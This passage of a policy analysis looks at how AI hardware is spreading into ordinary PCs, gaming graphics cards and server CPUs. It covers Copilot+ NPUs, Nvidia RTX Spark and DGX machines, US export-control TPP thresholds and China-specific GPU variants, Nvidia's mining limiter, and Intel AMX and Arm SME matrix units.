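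Windows also picks the chip for video sharpening. According to Microsoft's *Get Started with AI Video Super Resolution (VSR)*, a Copilot+ PC always uses the NPU and other PCs use the CPU. Developers can't choose the CPU on a Copilot+ PC. Microsoft recommends a CPU with at least four cores, a base speed of 3 gigahertz and 32 megabytes of cache, the fast memory on the chip. Windows will still try to run the function on weaker CPUs, but the video may stutter.

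The AI function is now part of the operating system, and the NPU is one of several places it can run. If a government banned NPUs in PCs, Phi Silica could still give the same answers on a graphics card. To restrict the function itself, the government could approach Microsoft, which decides which PCs can get the model. Windows downloads the model only when an app requests it. Microsoft already makes Phi Silica's features unavailable in China, whatever chip a PC contains.

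As on phones, that control covers only the built-in model. Foundry Local runs openly available models on ordinary PCs. Microsoft also planned to let anyone download Aion 1.0 Instruct, a smaller and faster successor to its built-in model, starting in July 2026.

### From Copilot+ to Hybrid Intelligence

In September 2026 Microsoft launched new Surface PCs that met the 40-TOPS requirement but didn't carry the Copilot+ label. *Microsoft is quietly killing the Copilot+ PC brand* (Huculak, 2026) quotes Brett Ostrum, who runs Surface, as saying, "These are not called Copilot+ PCs." Qualcomm's head of computing expected the Copilot+ features to continue, probably without the name. *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* (Giret, 2026) reported that PC makers were also moving away from the label.

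Huculak blames much of the brand's trouble on Recall, the feature that was supposed to sell the new PCs. Security concerns forced Microsoft to delay and redesign it. But Microsoft's page for business customers still used the brand name, as did some press coverage of the next launch.

That launch came on 7 October, when Microsoft presented what it calls Hybrid Intelligence. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*, described a version of Windows meant for AI agents, with many tasks running on the PC. In its announcement, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, the company promises software that routes each task to the PC or the cloud.

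Microsoft had given an example in June, using GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that works through typed commands. An agent in a data centre plans the work, estimates how hard each step is, and sends the steps that a smaller model can handle to one on the developer's PC. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that the routing software, HydraFusion, was due as an experimental preview in October. Features for the Copilot chatbot were to follow over the coming months.

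The main attraction of running a model on the PC is cost. A developer usually pays a data centre for each token, whereas a model on the PC costs only electricity once the machine is paid for. An agent may use many tokens on a long task, so moving just the easy steps to the PC could save a lot.

This arrangement complicates restraint because a single request is now processed partly in a data centre and partly on a PC. A regulator who monitors data centres would see the planning and the hard steps but miss the rest. If limits on data centres made cloud tokens more expensive, companies would have a reason to send more work to PCs. But they could move only the work that the smaller model does well enough, and the agent that makes the plan would still run in the data centre.

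Windows is also gaining a way to record what agents do. Microsoft Execution Containers, a security feature that became generally available in October, limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Windows gives each contained agent its own identity and records its actions under that identity, so a company's IT staff can distinguish them from the employee's. In principle, a regulator could use these records to identify which programs are running as agents. However, Microsoft intended the records for companies that want to supervise their own agents, and they would reveal little about a developer who avoids the feature.

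### Forecasts and sales of AI PCs

The market research firm Gartner calls any PC with an NPU an "AI PC". The term includes Macs and PCs with NPUs well below 40 TOPS, so it covers far more machines than Copilot+ does. Gartner (2024) first predicted that AI PCs would make up 43 percent of shipments in 2025. A year later, Gartner (2025) cut that to 31 percent:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
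| Forecast of September 2024 | 17% (43 million) | 43% (114 million) | Not given |
| Forecast of August 2025 | 15.6% (38 million) | 31.0% (78 million) | 54.7% (143 million) |

Gartner attributed the slower growth to tariffs and to buyers who postponed purchases because of economic uncertainty. But total PC shipments grew 9.1 percent in 2025, to more than 270 million (Gartner, 2026). The original forecast implied a total of about 266 million (114 million ÷ 0.43). Makers shipped at least that many PCs, but far fewer of them had an NPU than forecast.

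The exact number for 2025 is uncertain. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) still estimated a 31 percent share, which would be about 84 million of 270 million PCs. If makers shipped the 78 million in the August forecast, the share was about 29 percent. Either way, the first forecast was at least 30 million machines too high.

Gartner expected AI PCs to make up 55 percent of shipments in 2026, and Counterpoint Research's *AI advanced PCs to surpass half of global shipments in 2026* also predicted a majority. Part of the demand came from companies replacing old PCs because Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025. Gartner's *Market Share Alert* (2026) says that upgrades to AI PCs helped business demand in the first quarter, but also that makers were building up stock before memory became more expensive, so strong shipments early in the year may partly have come at the expense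 of later months.

Microsoft gave a more recent figure at the October event, where Davuluri said that more than 40 percent of the laptops being built for business were Copilot+ PCs, according to *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026). Gartner had forecast that 59 percent of laptops and 42 percent of desktops would have NPUs in 2026. Microsoft's figure fits that forecast reasonably well, since Gartner also counts laptops whose NPUs are too slow for Copilot+. It doesn't confirm the forecast, because it leaves out consumer laptops and all desktops.

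Even if the 2026 forecast proves right, most PCs in use will not have an NPU for some time. Gartner's figures for 2023 to 2026 add up to about 280 million AI PCs, roughly one year's sales of all PCs. People keep PCs for several years, and Gartner expected AI PCs to become the norm only by 2029.

### Are the NPUs idle?

Sales figures are weak evidence that buyers wanted the NPU, because a circuit that comes with every new laptop can spread without much demand for it. In 2024 Gartner thought businesses were unlikely to pay extra for AI features. It expected them to buy AI PCs anyway, to be ready for future software and because large companies would soon have no other laptops to choose from.

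Microsoft's best evidence of use is Davuluri's statement in October that Windows PCs were running more than 2 trillion inferences a month locally, for search, images, video calls and other purposes. That total is compatible with quite light use, because an inference can be very small. If a camera effect runs a network once for each frame, at 30 frames per second, one hour of video calls produces 108,000 inferences. At that rate, 2 trillion inferences correspond to about 18.5 million hours of calls, which is some 22 minutes per PC each month if spread over 50 million PCs. The real mix of uses will be different.

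A study that Microsoft commissioned from the consulting firm Forrester projected that each user of a Copilot+ PC would save up to five hours a week. The figure is a projection for one imaginary company of 2,000 employees, so it can't show what real buyers do with the NPU.

Other signs also suggest limited interest. Microsoft and its partners are dropping the label meant to make people look for an NPU. Bowden (2026) wrote in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* that the new features follow "a period of stagnation". Overclock3D's *Is Microsoft making NPUs useless?* suggests that chip makers might do better to use the NPU's space for a larger built-in GPU, now that graphics cards can run the language model.

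That suggestion makes more sense for desktops than for laptops. Desktops are always plugged in, and many already have a fast graphics card. Microsoft warns that running Phi Silica on a laptop's GPU may significantly shorten battery life. A low-power circuit is useful for camera effects and translated captions, which can run for hours, even if the owner never chats with a local model.

Idle NPUs weaken the claim that AI and general-purpose computing are merging, because they show that the circuits have spread faster than the work they were built for. But a rule based on circuits would apply whether or not the NPU is used, so it would cover even a PC whose owner only writes letters. That owner would not lose much by losing the NPU. A PC with an idle NPU may also still do a lot of AI work on its GPU, as the machines built for large models do.

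### PCs for large models

Microsoft now wants ordinary PCs to run models such as its Aion 1.0 Plan, which has 14 billion parameters and can handle up to 32,000 tokens at once. It is meant to call other programs, manage files and direct smaller agents without using the cloud. Microsoft said in June that the model would come with Windows on "capable devices".

This model would be a tight fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory required of a Copilot+ PC. With 4-bit weights, it would take up 7 gigabytes, before counting the data for the conversation. A laptop that reads 130 gigabytes per second could generate at most about 19 tokens per second with it (130 ÷ 7). That may be acceptable for an agent working in the background, but it is slow for a chat in which the model reasons before each answer.

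Larger models need more memory, and a new kind of PC provides it. Nvidia's RTX Spark chip has a CPU and a GPU that share one pool of memory, so a model can use most of the memory in the machine. On a gaming card, a model normally has to fit into the card's own memory. Microsoft sells the chip in the Surface Laptop Ultra, which starts at $2,599, and in the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a small desktop for developers that costs $5,999 and has 128 gigabytes of memory. Microsoft planned to ship the Dev Box to American customers from November 2026.

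The Information's *Microsoft Debuts Nvidia-Powered PCs with On-Device AI, Following Apple's Breakout Hit* describes the new PCs as a response to Apple's Mac mini, a small desktop that had already become popular with AI developers because it can run models itself. Apple's Mac chips also share memory between the CPU and GPU. The Mac mini is a better example of merging than a machine designed for AI developers, because it is an ordinary home computer that turned out to be useful for AI.

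Microsoft says Nvidia's RTX Spark takes about half as long as Apple's M5 Pro to produce the first token of an answer, and generates images about four times as fast and video about six times as fast. All three tasks depend heavily on arithmetic. The comparison, as Millward reports it, omits how fast each chip generates the rest of an answer, where memory bandwidth matters more and the gap could be much smaller.

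### Fitting a model into 128 gigabytes

Microsoft says that the Surface Laptop Ultra can run models with more than 120 billion parameters. A 120-billion-parameter model needs 240 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits each, or 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Microsoft and its partners use fewer than 4 bits per weight to fit larger models.

Microsoft's coding model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, will use 3 bits per weight on these PCs, making it about 80 percent smaller, as one would expect when going from 16 bits to 3. A version of Nvidia's Nemotron with more than 70 billion parameters will use 2 bits and take up just over 20 gigabytes. Microsoft also plans to adapt DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion parameters. It would need 142 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is too much, but about 107 at 3 bits, leaving some 20 gigabytes for Windows and everything else.

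In Nvidia's comparisons, 4-bit models lost very little quality relative to 16-bit ones, but cutting to 2 or 3 bits is more drastic. Microsoft promises that its compressed coding model still writes good code. Without scores for the full and compressed versions of the same model, it is hard to know how much quality is lost in making the models fit on these PCs.

Speed is the other limitation. With a memory bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second, a model with 60 gigabytes of weights could generate only five tokens per second. Models that use a small fraction of their weights for each token are several times faster, but they still need memory for all of them. A PC for AI developers therefore needs a lot of memory relative to its arithmetic speed.

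The most powerful of the new machines is the DGX Station for Windows, a deskside computer that contains Nvidia's GB300, a chip from the same family as those in its AI data centres. Microsoft says the machine can run models with up to 1 trillion parameters. A model of that size takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Dell and HP planned to sell versions of the machine from late 2026.

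### The computing power of the Nvidia machines

Microsoft advertises the Dev Box as delivering up to 1 petaflop, or 1,000 trillion operations per second. According to a footnote, this is a theoretical figure for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity. Sparsity means that many of the weights are zero. Nvidia's chips can skip half of the multiplications when two of every four weights are zero, and the advertised speed includes the skipped operations.

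A model gains this speed only if its developer has prepared the weights to fit the pattern. US export rules therefore count the speed without sparsity, and the H100's TPP of 15,840 is calculated the same way. For the Dev Box, this halves the advertised petaflop to about 500 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 500 × 4 = 2,000, or about 13 percent of the H100's.

Nvidia rates the data-centre version of the GB300's graphics processor at about 15 petaflops with 4-bit numbers and no sparsity. If the version in the desk-side DGX Station is as fast, its TPP is about 15,000 teraflops × 4 bits = 60,000.

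| Windows machine | 4-bit speed without sparsity | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot+ PC (minimum NPU only) | Rated at 8 bits: 40 TOPS | 320 | 0.02 |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | About 500 TOPS | 2,000 | 0.13 |
| DGX Station for Windows | About 15,000 TOPS | 60,000 | 3.8 |

The faster machines can also do some training. Microsoft lists fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data, among the uses of the Dev Box. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule. With a TPP of 2,000, the Dev Box can do about 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that nominal speed the job would take 24 minutes, and perhaps an hour or two in practice. A desktop PC can now adapt an existing model, although training a large one from scratch takes far more computation.

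### How long the best models take to reach a PC

Microsoft says that RTX Spark machines offer the capabilities of last year's best AI models and that the DGX Station offers those of last quarter's best. Microsoft makes these sales claims without specifying which models or tests it had in mind.

An independent estimate suggests that the claim for the cheaper machines is at least plausible. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that models that fit on a single high-end gaming card trailed the best models in performance by roughly 6 to 12 months. It warned that the lag could be longer in everyday use, because developers may tune small open models to do well on particular benchmarks. The estimate can't be applied directly to either of Microsoft's claims, because it predates the models of 2026, when the best models improved quickly, and because a gaming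 card has much less memory than an RTX Spark machine.

A delay of about a year would still matter a great deal for restraint. If a government limited the use of a dangerous capability only in data centres, people might be able to run something comparable at home a year later. Somebody would first have to train the smaller model and release its weights, so a limit on either step could prevent this without restricting PCs, provided it came into force before the model was available. Afterwards, the government would have to deal with copies on an unknown number of machines.

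### Telling one PC from another

Microsoft's 40-TOPS requirement in effect separated AI PCs from other PCs by a number on a datasheet. Microsoft wrote both the rule and the software it applied to, and had a commercial interest in keeping the distinction. It still began to relax the rule after two years, because graphics cards that people already owned could run the same model. A government that identified AI computing by the presence or speed of an NPU would face the same problem, with less control over the software.

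As with phones, a limit on speed would work better. A limit of half the speed of an H100 would exempt both a typical Copilot+ laptop and the Dev Box, but would cover the DGX Station, even though it runs Windows and fits beside a desk.

The wording of an exemption would therefore matter. If a rule exempted "personal computers" as a category, a company could buy DGX Stations, each with almost four H100s' worth of computing power. Exempting machines below a certain TPP instead could leave nearly all Windows users unaffected for now, but the regulator would have to check the speed without sparsity.

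## Gaming graphics cards under AI export controls

US export law has an exemption for consumer chips. Gaming graphics cards are the hardest case for it because they have the same kind of matrix units as data-centre chips and much of the speed.

### From link speed to performance density

In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for selling the fastest AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if its arithmetic speed, measured in much the same way as TPP, reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, which needed no licence.

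The condition on link speed also excluded gaming cards from the controls. The RTX 4090, which Nvidia launched the same month, wasn't covered, however fast its arithmetic, because it exchanges data with the rest of a PC at about 64 gigabytes per second, roughly a tenth of the threshold.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition on links, having learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. The revised rule uses TPP together with a second measure:

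**performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres**

The rule uses density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a designer splits a data-centre chip with an area of 800 square millimetres and a TPP of 6,000 into three equal parts. Each part has a TPP of only 2,000, but its density is still 7.5. Each part therefore needs a licence, because the rule requires one for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

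For exports to China, the 2023 thresholds work like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Chips for data centres | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Advance notice |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence | Exempt |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice | Exempt |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice | Exempt |

The thresholds apply to any chip with digital processing units, including CPUs. The bureau added the consumer exemption, shown in the last column, to keep the rule from covering more and more ordinary chips as they improved. But the exemption ends at a fixed TPP of 4,800, so it only delays that problem.

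### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

A chip's column depends on whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. To use the notice procedure, an exporter has to give the Bureau of Industry and Security a data sheet or other document showing whether the maker intends the chip for data centres or consumers. The Bureau also asks for the chip's TPP and density.

This test can separate products that are physically almost the same. Nvidia uses the same chip design, the AD102, in both the RTX 4090 and the L40S, a data-centre card. The L40S is about 11 percent faster, but both have a TPP above 4,800. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter needs a licence to send the L40S to China, while advance notice may be enough for the RTX 4090.

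The notice procedure is called License Exception NAC, for "Notified Advanced Computing". The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify the bureau before the first shipment. Officials then have 25 days to review the notice with other agencies. If they object, the exporter can't use the exception. The chips may never go to a military user.

This procedure is less demanding than a licence, but it hardly suits the way people buy graphics cards. The bureau's guidance allows only one end user per notice and excludes distributors as parties. A company can use it to order 500 cards for its own engineers, but a wholesaler can't use it to supply computer shops, so for the retail market the procedure probably works much like a ban.

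### The RTX 4090 and its Chinese versions

Nvidia advertises the RTX 4090 as performing 1,321 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, assuming sparsity. Without sparsity it performs half that, about 660.6 trillion. The card's TPP is therefore 660.6 × 8 = 5,285, a third of an H100's and slightly more than the A100's 4,992. The chip's area is about 609 square millimetres, so its performance density is 8.7.

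That explains why the revised rule covered a gaming card. The 2022 threshold most obviously targeted the A100, and two years after that chip's release Nvidia was selling gamers a card with a similar TPP, the RTX 4090. Once the bureau stopped considering link speed, the RTX 4090 exceeded a threshold meant for data-centre chips.

Nvidia responded in December 2023 with the RTX 4090 D for China. It has 114 working clusters of cores instead of 128, which cuts the TPP to 5,285 × 114 ÷ 128 = 4,707, or 2 percent below the threshold. Its density is still about 7.7, high enough that exporters would need a licence if Nvidia sold the same chip for data centres. They can export the card without one only because of the consumer exemption.

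The next generation followed the same pattern. The RTX 5090 of January 2025 has a TPP of about 6,700. Its Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, kept all the cores but had lower AI speed, for a TPP of 4,750:

| Card | Speed without sparsity | TPP | Share of an H100's TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 661 TOPS at 8 bits | 5,285 | 33% |
| RTX 4090 D | 588 TOPS at 8 bits | 4,707 | 30% |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 TOPS at 4 bits | 6,704 | 42% |
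| RTX 5090 D | 1,188 TOPS at 4 bits | 4,750 | 30% |

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to export chips with high memory bandwidth, a restriction aimed at the H20, a data-centre chip for China. Press reports put the limit at 1,400 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090 D, a gaming card, has a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, which is above that limit. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the card with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second.

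Chinese gamers lost a modest amount of performance, and Nvidia could still sell them a card, the RTX 4090 D. The export controls spared ordinary users fairly well but were less effective at limiting AI, because the RTX 4090 D has 89 percent of the original card's total processing performance (TPP) and anyone who wants more computing power can buy more cards.

### The rules in late 2026

The 2023 categories remained in place through several later changes. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the entry for the most strictly controlled chips, mainly to make chip factories presume that an advanced chip falls under that entry unless someone shows otherwise. Another rule that month imposed worldwide licensing and changed the notice procedure, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the worldwide rule and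 not enforce it.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had generally refused licences to export these chips to China, began considering applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau gives the example of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory.

The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips. The total computing power of the chips it sends to China may be no more than half that of the same product it has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Applications that don't meet these conditions still face a presumption of denial.

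A Chinese company can hope to get a data-centre chip with three times the TPP of an RTX 4090 if it accepts this scrutiny. The rule makes gaming cards less attractive as substitutes, at least for companies that can get a licence. It does little for a shop that wants to stock the RTX 5090, because the conditions are written for a known buyer with a data centre, even though the card is well below both limits.

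A further rule came in November 2026, meant to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions by remotely using chips in other countries' data centres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gives companies with sales under way 90 days to get them. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes the 90 days as the time before the rule takes effect. Either way, the period ends in mid-February 2027. The rule mainly concerns who uses a data centre, which isn't an issue for a card in somebody's home.

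Gamers in the United States have nevertheless noticed the export rules. In autumn 2026 the American retailer Micro Center was asking RTX 5090 buyers for identification and a declaration that they would not export the card. The paperwork follows federal advice on preventing diversion but doesn't appear to be legally required, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* describes the experience of a customer who bought a complete PC containing the card.

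The shop has some reason to be careful. Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*, reports that American prosecutors have accused the head of a Californian technology company of smuggling over $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. Both gaming cards are named in the case. If the accusation is true, somebody thought the cards were worth smuggling even though China could legally buy only somewhat slower versions.

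### The case for exempting consumer cards

Export controls apply only at the border, but a broader restraint on AI would also have to deal with the cards people already own. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider this problem for an international agreement that would put a tamper-resistant processor in AI chips to check or limit their use. They conclude that the agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs.

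Aarne and Petrie's argument relies on how large buyers behave. Major companies already avoid gaming cards for legal and practical reasons, even though the cards may give more computing power for the money. Anyone gathering enough of them for a large project would need a noticeable share of the world's supply, and inspectors or intelligence agencies would probably find out. Small users would still have some computing power, but Aarne and Petrie expect that they could do little harm with it as long as they couldn't get the weights of powerful models.

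They add that recalling the cards already sold would be impractical. Malicious users could keep using those cards, so a ban on new ones would heavily burden ordinary buyers and hardly hinder the people it was meant to stop.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reaches a more guarded conclusion. Its paper *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, advises the US government to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips "for now", because nobody has proposed a purely technical definition that chip designers could not get around. The paper also recommends that officials refuse the notice procedure for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs, and for buyers on the government's list of restricted companies.

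### How small is the gap?

All these arguments would be easy if gaming cards were bad at AI. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the best ones are not dramatically less powerful than data-centre GPUs. How large the gap looks depends on what one measures and on which data-centre chip one chooses:

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 6,704 | 15,840 | About 60,000 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
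| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Links to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

The RTX 5090 has more than 40 percent of the H100's TPP and over half its memory bandwidth. The GB300, released the same year as the RTX 5090, has nine times the RTX 5090's TPP. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035.

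TPP also somewhat overstates how well gaming cards can train AI models. Training programs usually multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total at 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Nvidia halves the speed of the RTX 4090's matrix units for this combination, to 165 trillion operations per second, while the H100 reaches 990 trillion. The H100 therefore has about three times the RTX 4090's TPP but is six times as fast at the arithmetic that matters most for training.

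The main legal barrier to using gaming cards in data centres is Nvidia's software licence, which prohibits running the consumer driver there. Nvidia has an obvious commercial motive for this restriction. According to IAPS, high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. Nvidia would not need the restriction if gaming cards were useless in data centres. The smaller the gap between the two kinds of chip, the more the export-control exemption for gaming cards relies on a private contract that Nvidia could change and smugglers would ignore. IAPS warns that Nvidia's incentives could reverse if consumer cards became its only way to earn money from China's AI market.

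Gaming cards are bulky and have too little memory for large models, but IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that fit them with new memory chips and reshape them for servers. It considers the remaining problems manageable with substantial engineering effort. The slow links between chips are harder to fix because they are part of the chip's design. They hinder large training runs, which split one model across many chips that must constantly exchange results.

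Gaming cards and data-centre chips differ most clearly in the speed of their links. The H100's links are seven times as fast as the RTX 5090's, while its TPP is only 2.4 times as high. The 2022 rule used this difference but set the threshold so close to the A100's speed that Nvidia could get under it with a small change. A threshold of perhaps 200 gigabytes per second would have covered the A800 and still exempted the RTX 4090. It would need updating, since the connection between a graphics card and its PC doubles in speed with each new standard. Aarne and Petrie mention a similar idea, a small tax on fast networking in consumer chips.

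The two works differ most on whether someone could gather enough cards. Aarne and Petrie think the world's supply is probably too small for a serious stockpile. IAPS simulated several scenarios and found that a well-resourced Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. It considers the upper end implausible because imports on that scale would provoke tighter controls.

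By a rough calculation, a stockpile of 100,000 RTX 4090s could train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, in about 46 days. This assumes that the training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as outside estimates suggest, and that each card achieves 30 percent of its 165 trillion operations per second, for a total of about 5 × 10¹⁸ per second. The slow links between cards might make even 30 percent optimistic. Still, the result fits IAPS's finding that a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 but would not keep up with the best models. IAPS also expects the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, so gaming cards would only supplement the supply of a country that makes its own chips. They could matter much more to a group that cannot make its own.

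The argument about recalling cards is strong for small users, because no government could collect millions of cards from private homes, and one card is enough to run or fine-tune a small model. It is weaker for stockpilers, who still have to buy their cards. Limits on new sales would make that slower and more expensive, and IAPS estimates that better policy and enforcement could cut the number of cards acquired to about a third. The impossibility of a recall is a reason to exempt old cards, but it is also a reason for a government to act before a very fast new gaming card is sold if it expects to regret the sale.

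The exemption therefore seems reasonable if regulators mainly worry about large training runs and watch for bulk purchases. It would be hard to defend if a few dozen cards were enough to do serious harm.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Instead of exempting gaming cards, a government could try to have them run games at full speed and AI programs slowly or not at all. There has been one large attempt to limit some uses of a card but not others.

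In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid card owners to do a particular calculation. That February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games would run normally. From May the company put the limit into new versions of several faster cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate". It also sold miners a separate line of processors without display outputs.

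Independent programmers first recovered part of the lost speed. In May 2022, about 15 months after the first limited card went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released software that mined at full speed on most of these cards. Ethereum ended mining that September, which removed most of the reason for the limit.

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, predicted failures of this sort in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk he gave in Berlin in December 2011. He argued that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except one that somebody dislikes. The nearest thing is a computer with hidden software that monitors its owner and overrides their instructions. Its secrets have to be kept from the owner, so owners will look for ways around the software, and one working method can spread to everyone.

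Nvidia's experience strongly supports this argument. The company designed the chip, wrote the driver and had to recognise only one well-known calculation. Owners could earn money from mining with each card, so a very large number of them had a reason to want the limit removed. AI would be harder to identify because a game may use the matrix units to sharpen its picture with a neural network, and those multiplications look much like the ones in a chatbot.

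But one commercial product can't prove that such limits never work. Nvidia wanted to make mining less profitable, not to protect national security, and it could tolerate failure. The mining limit also had to recognise a program, whereas other limits slow down a whole class of arithmetic. The RTX 4090's half-speed limit on arithmetic with 32-bit totals is one of these. It has lasted much longer than the mining limit, and there is no publicly known way to remove it. The drawback is that it slows every program that uses this arithmetic, including harmless ones.

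Game consoles are another partial exception. Aarne and Petrie mention them as consumer devices that make it difficult to run arbitrary software. A console runs only programs its maker has approved, so it doesn't have to detect forbidden ones. Doctorow would call it a general-purpose computer with a lock, and some owners break such locks. A government could require the same restriction on graphics cards, but then hobbyists and scientists would need permission to run their own code.

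Doctorow's argument also doesn't apply to most of the export rules, because they don't depend on what a card is running. A customs officer can check a card's TPP, and an inspector can count the cards in a warehouse, without hidden software on anyone's computer.

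## Server processors with built-in matrix units

Most websites, databases and company software run on server CPUs from Intel and AMD, or on CPUs based on designs from the British company Arm. These are among the most general-purpose chips. But in January 2023 Intel launched Xeon server processors with a matrix unit in every core, and by 2024 some Xeons were fast enough to fall under the US export rules for AI chips.

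### From vector instructions to matrix units

A basic CPU instruction adds or multiplies a single pair of numbers. Vector instructions apply the same operation to a whole row of numbers, and CPU makers have offered them since the 1990s. Intel's AVX-512 instructions work on 512-bit rows, which can each hold 64 eight-bit numbers. Video encoders and physics simulations also use vector instructions, so a chip that has them isn't necessarily an AI chip.

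Intel later added vector instructions for neural networks. One of them multiplies 64 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products to running totals, for a total of 128 operations. Most recent Xeon cores have two vector units, so a core can complete 256 operations per clock cycle. It runs at two to four billion cycles per second.

The matrix unit, AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions), raises that to 2,048 operations per cycle, according to Intel's *Performance Index* (2026). It does so by using each number more often. A vector instruction takes two rows of 64 numbers and forms 64 products, using each number once, while AMX takes two blocks of 1,024 numbers and forms 16,384 products, using each number 16 times.

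### One multiplication with AMX

Intel (2026) describes the unit in its manual for programmers. Each core has eight tiles, which are small stores of one kilobyte each, and a grid of multiply-accumulate circuits that works on them. To multiply a matrix of 8-bit inputs by a matrix of 8-bit weights, a program goes through these steps:

1. It tells the processor how many rows and columns each tile will have.
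2. It loads a block of inputs into one tile, as 16 rows of 64 numbers. In a language model, each row can belong to a different token.
3. It loads a block of weights into a second tile, with 64 weights for each of 16 outputs.
4. With a single instruction, it multiplies the two tiles and adds the results to a third tile, which holds 16 × 16 running totals of 32 bits each.
5. It loads the next blocks and repeats the multiplication until it has covered both matrices, then writes the totals to memory.

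The grid in step 4 has 16 × 16 cells. In each cycle, every cell multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds the products to a running total. For example, with the inputs (2, 1, 3, 4) and the weights (1, 0, 2, 5), a cell adds 2 + 0 + 6 + 20 = 28. Four multiply-accumulates in each of 256 cells make 1,024 per cycle, or 2,048 operations, which is Intel's figure. The grid handles one row of inputs per cycle, so a full tile occupies the grid for 16 cycles.

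When a model generates an answer for one user, the grid has only one row of inputs to process, which takes about one cycle, and then it waits for the next kilobyte of weights. AMX, like a phone's NPU, therefore helps more with processing prompts than with generating answers, unless the server batches many users' requests.

### Arm's SME2 and the shared x86 extension

Arm's version is the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), whose second generation is SME2. *Arm Scalable Matrix Extension (SME) Introduction* (Xiu, 2024) explains that SME relies on the outer product, which multiplies every number in one row by every number in another. For example, the rows (4, 5) and (2, 3) give 4×2, 4×3, 5×2 and 5×3, and two rows of 16 numbers give 256 products. Doubling the row length therefore quadruples the work per instruction, and Arm lets chip designers choose a row length from 128 to 2,048 bits.

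Arm's own first designs with SME2 were mainly for smartphones, according to XPU.pub's *Arm Reveals Lumex IP for Mobile Clients*. But Zheng and colleagues list SME as a feature of both Apple's M4, a chip for Macs and iPads, and a server processor called LX2, so the same matrix instructions already exist in tablets and servers.

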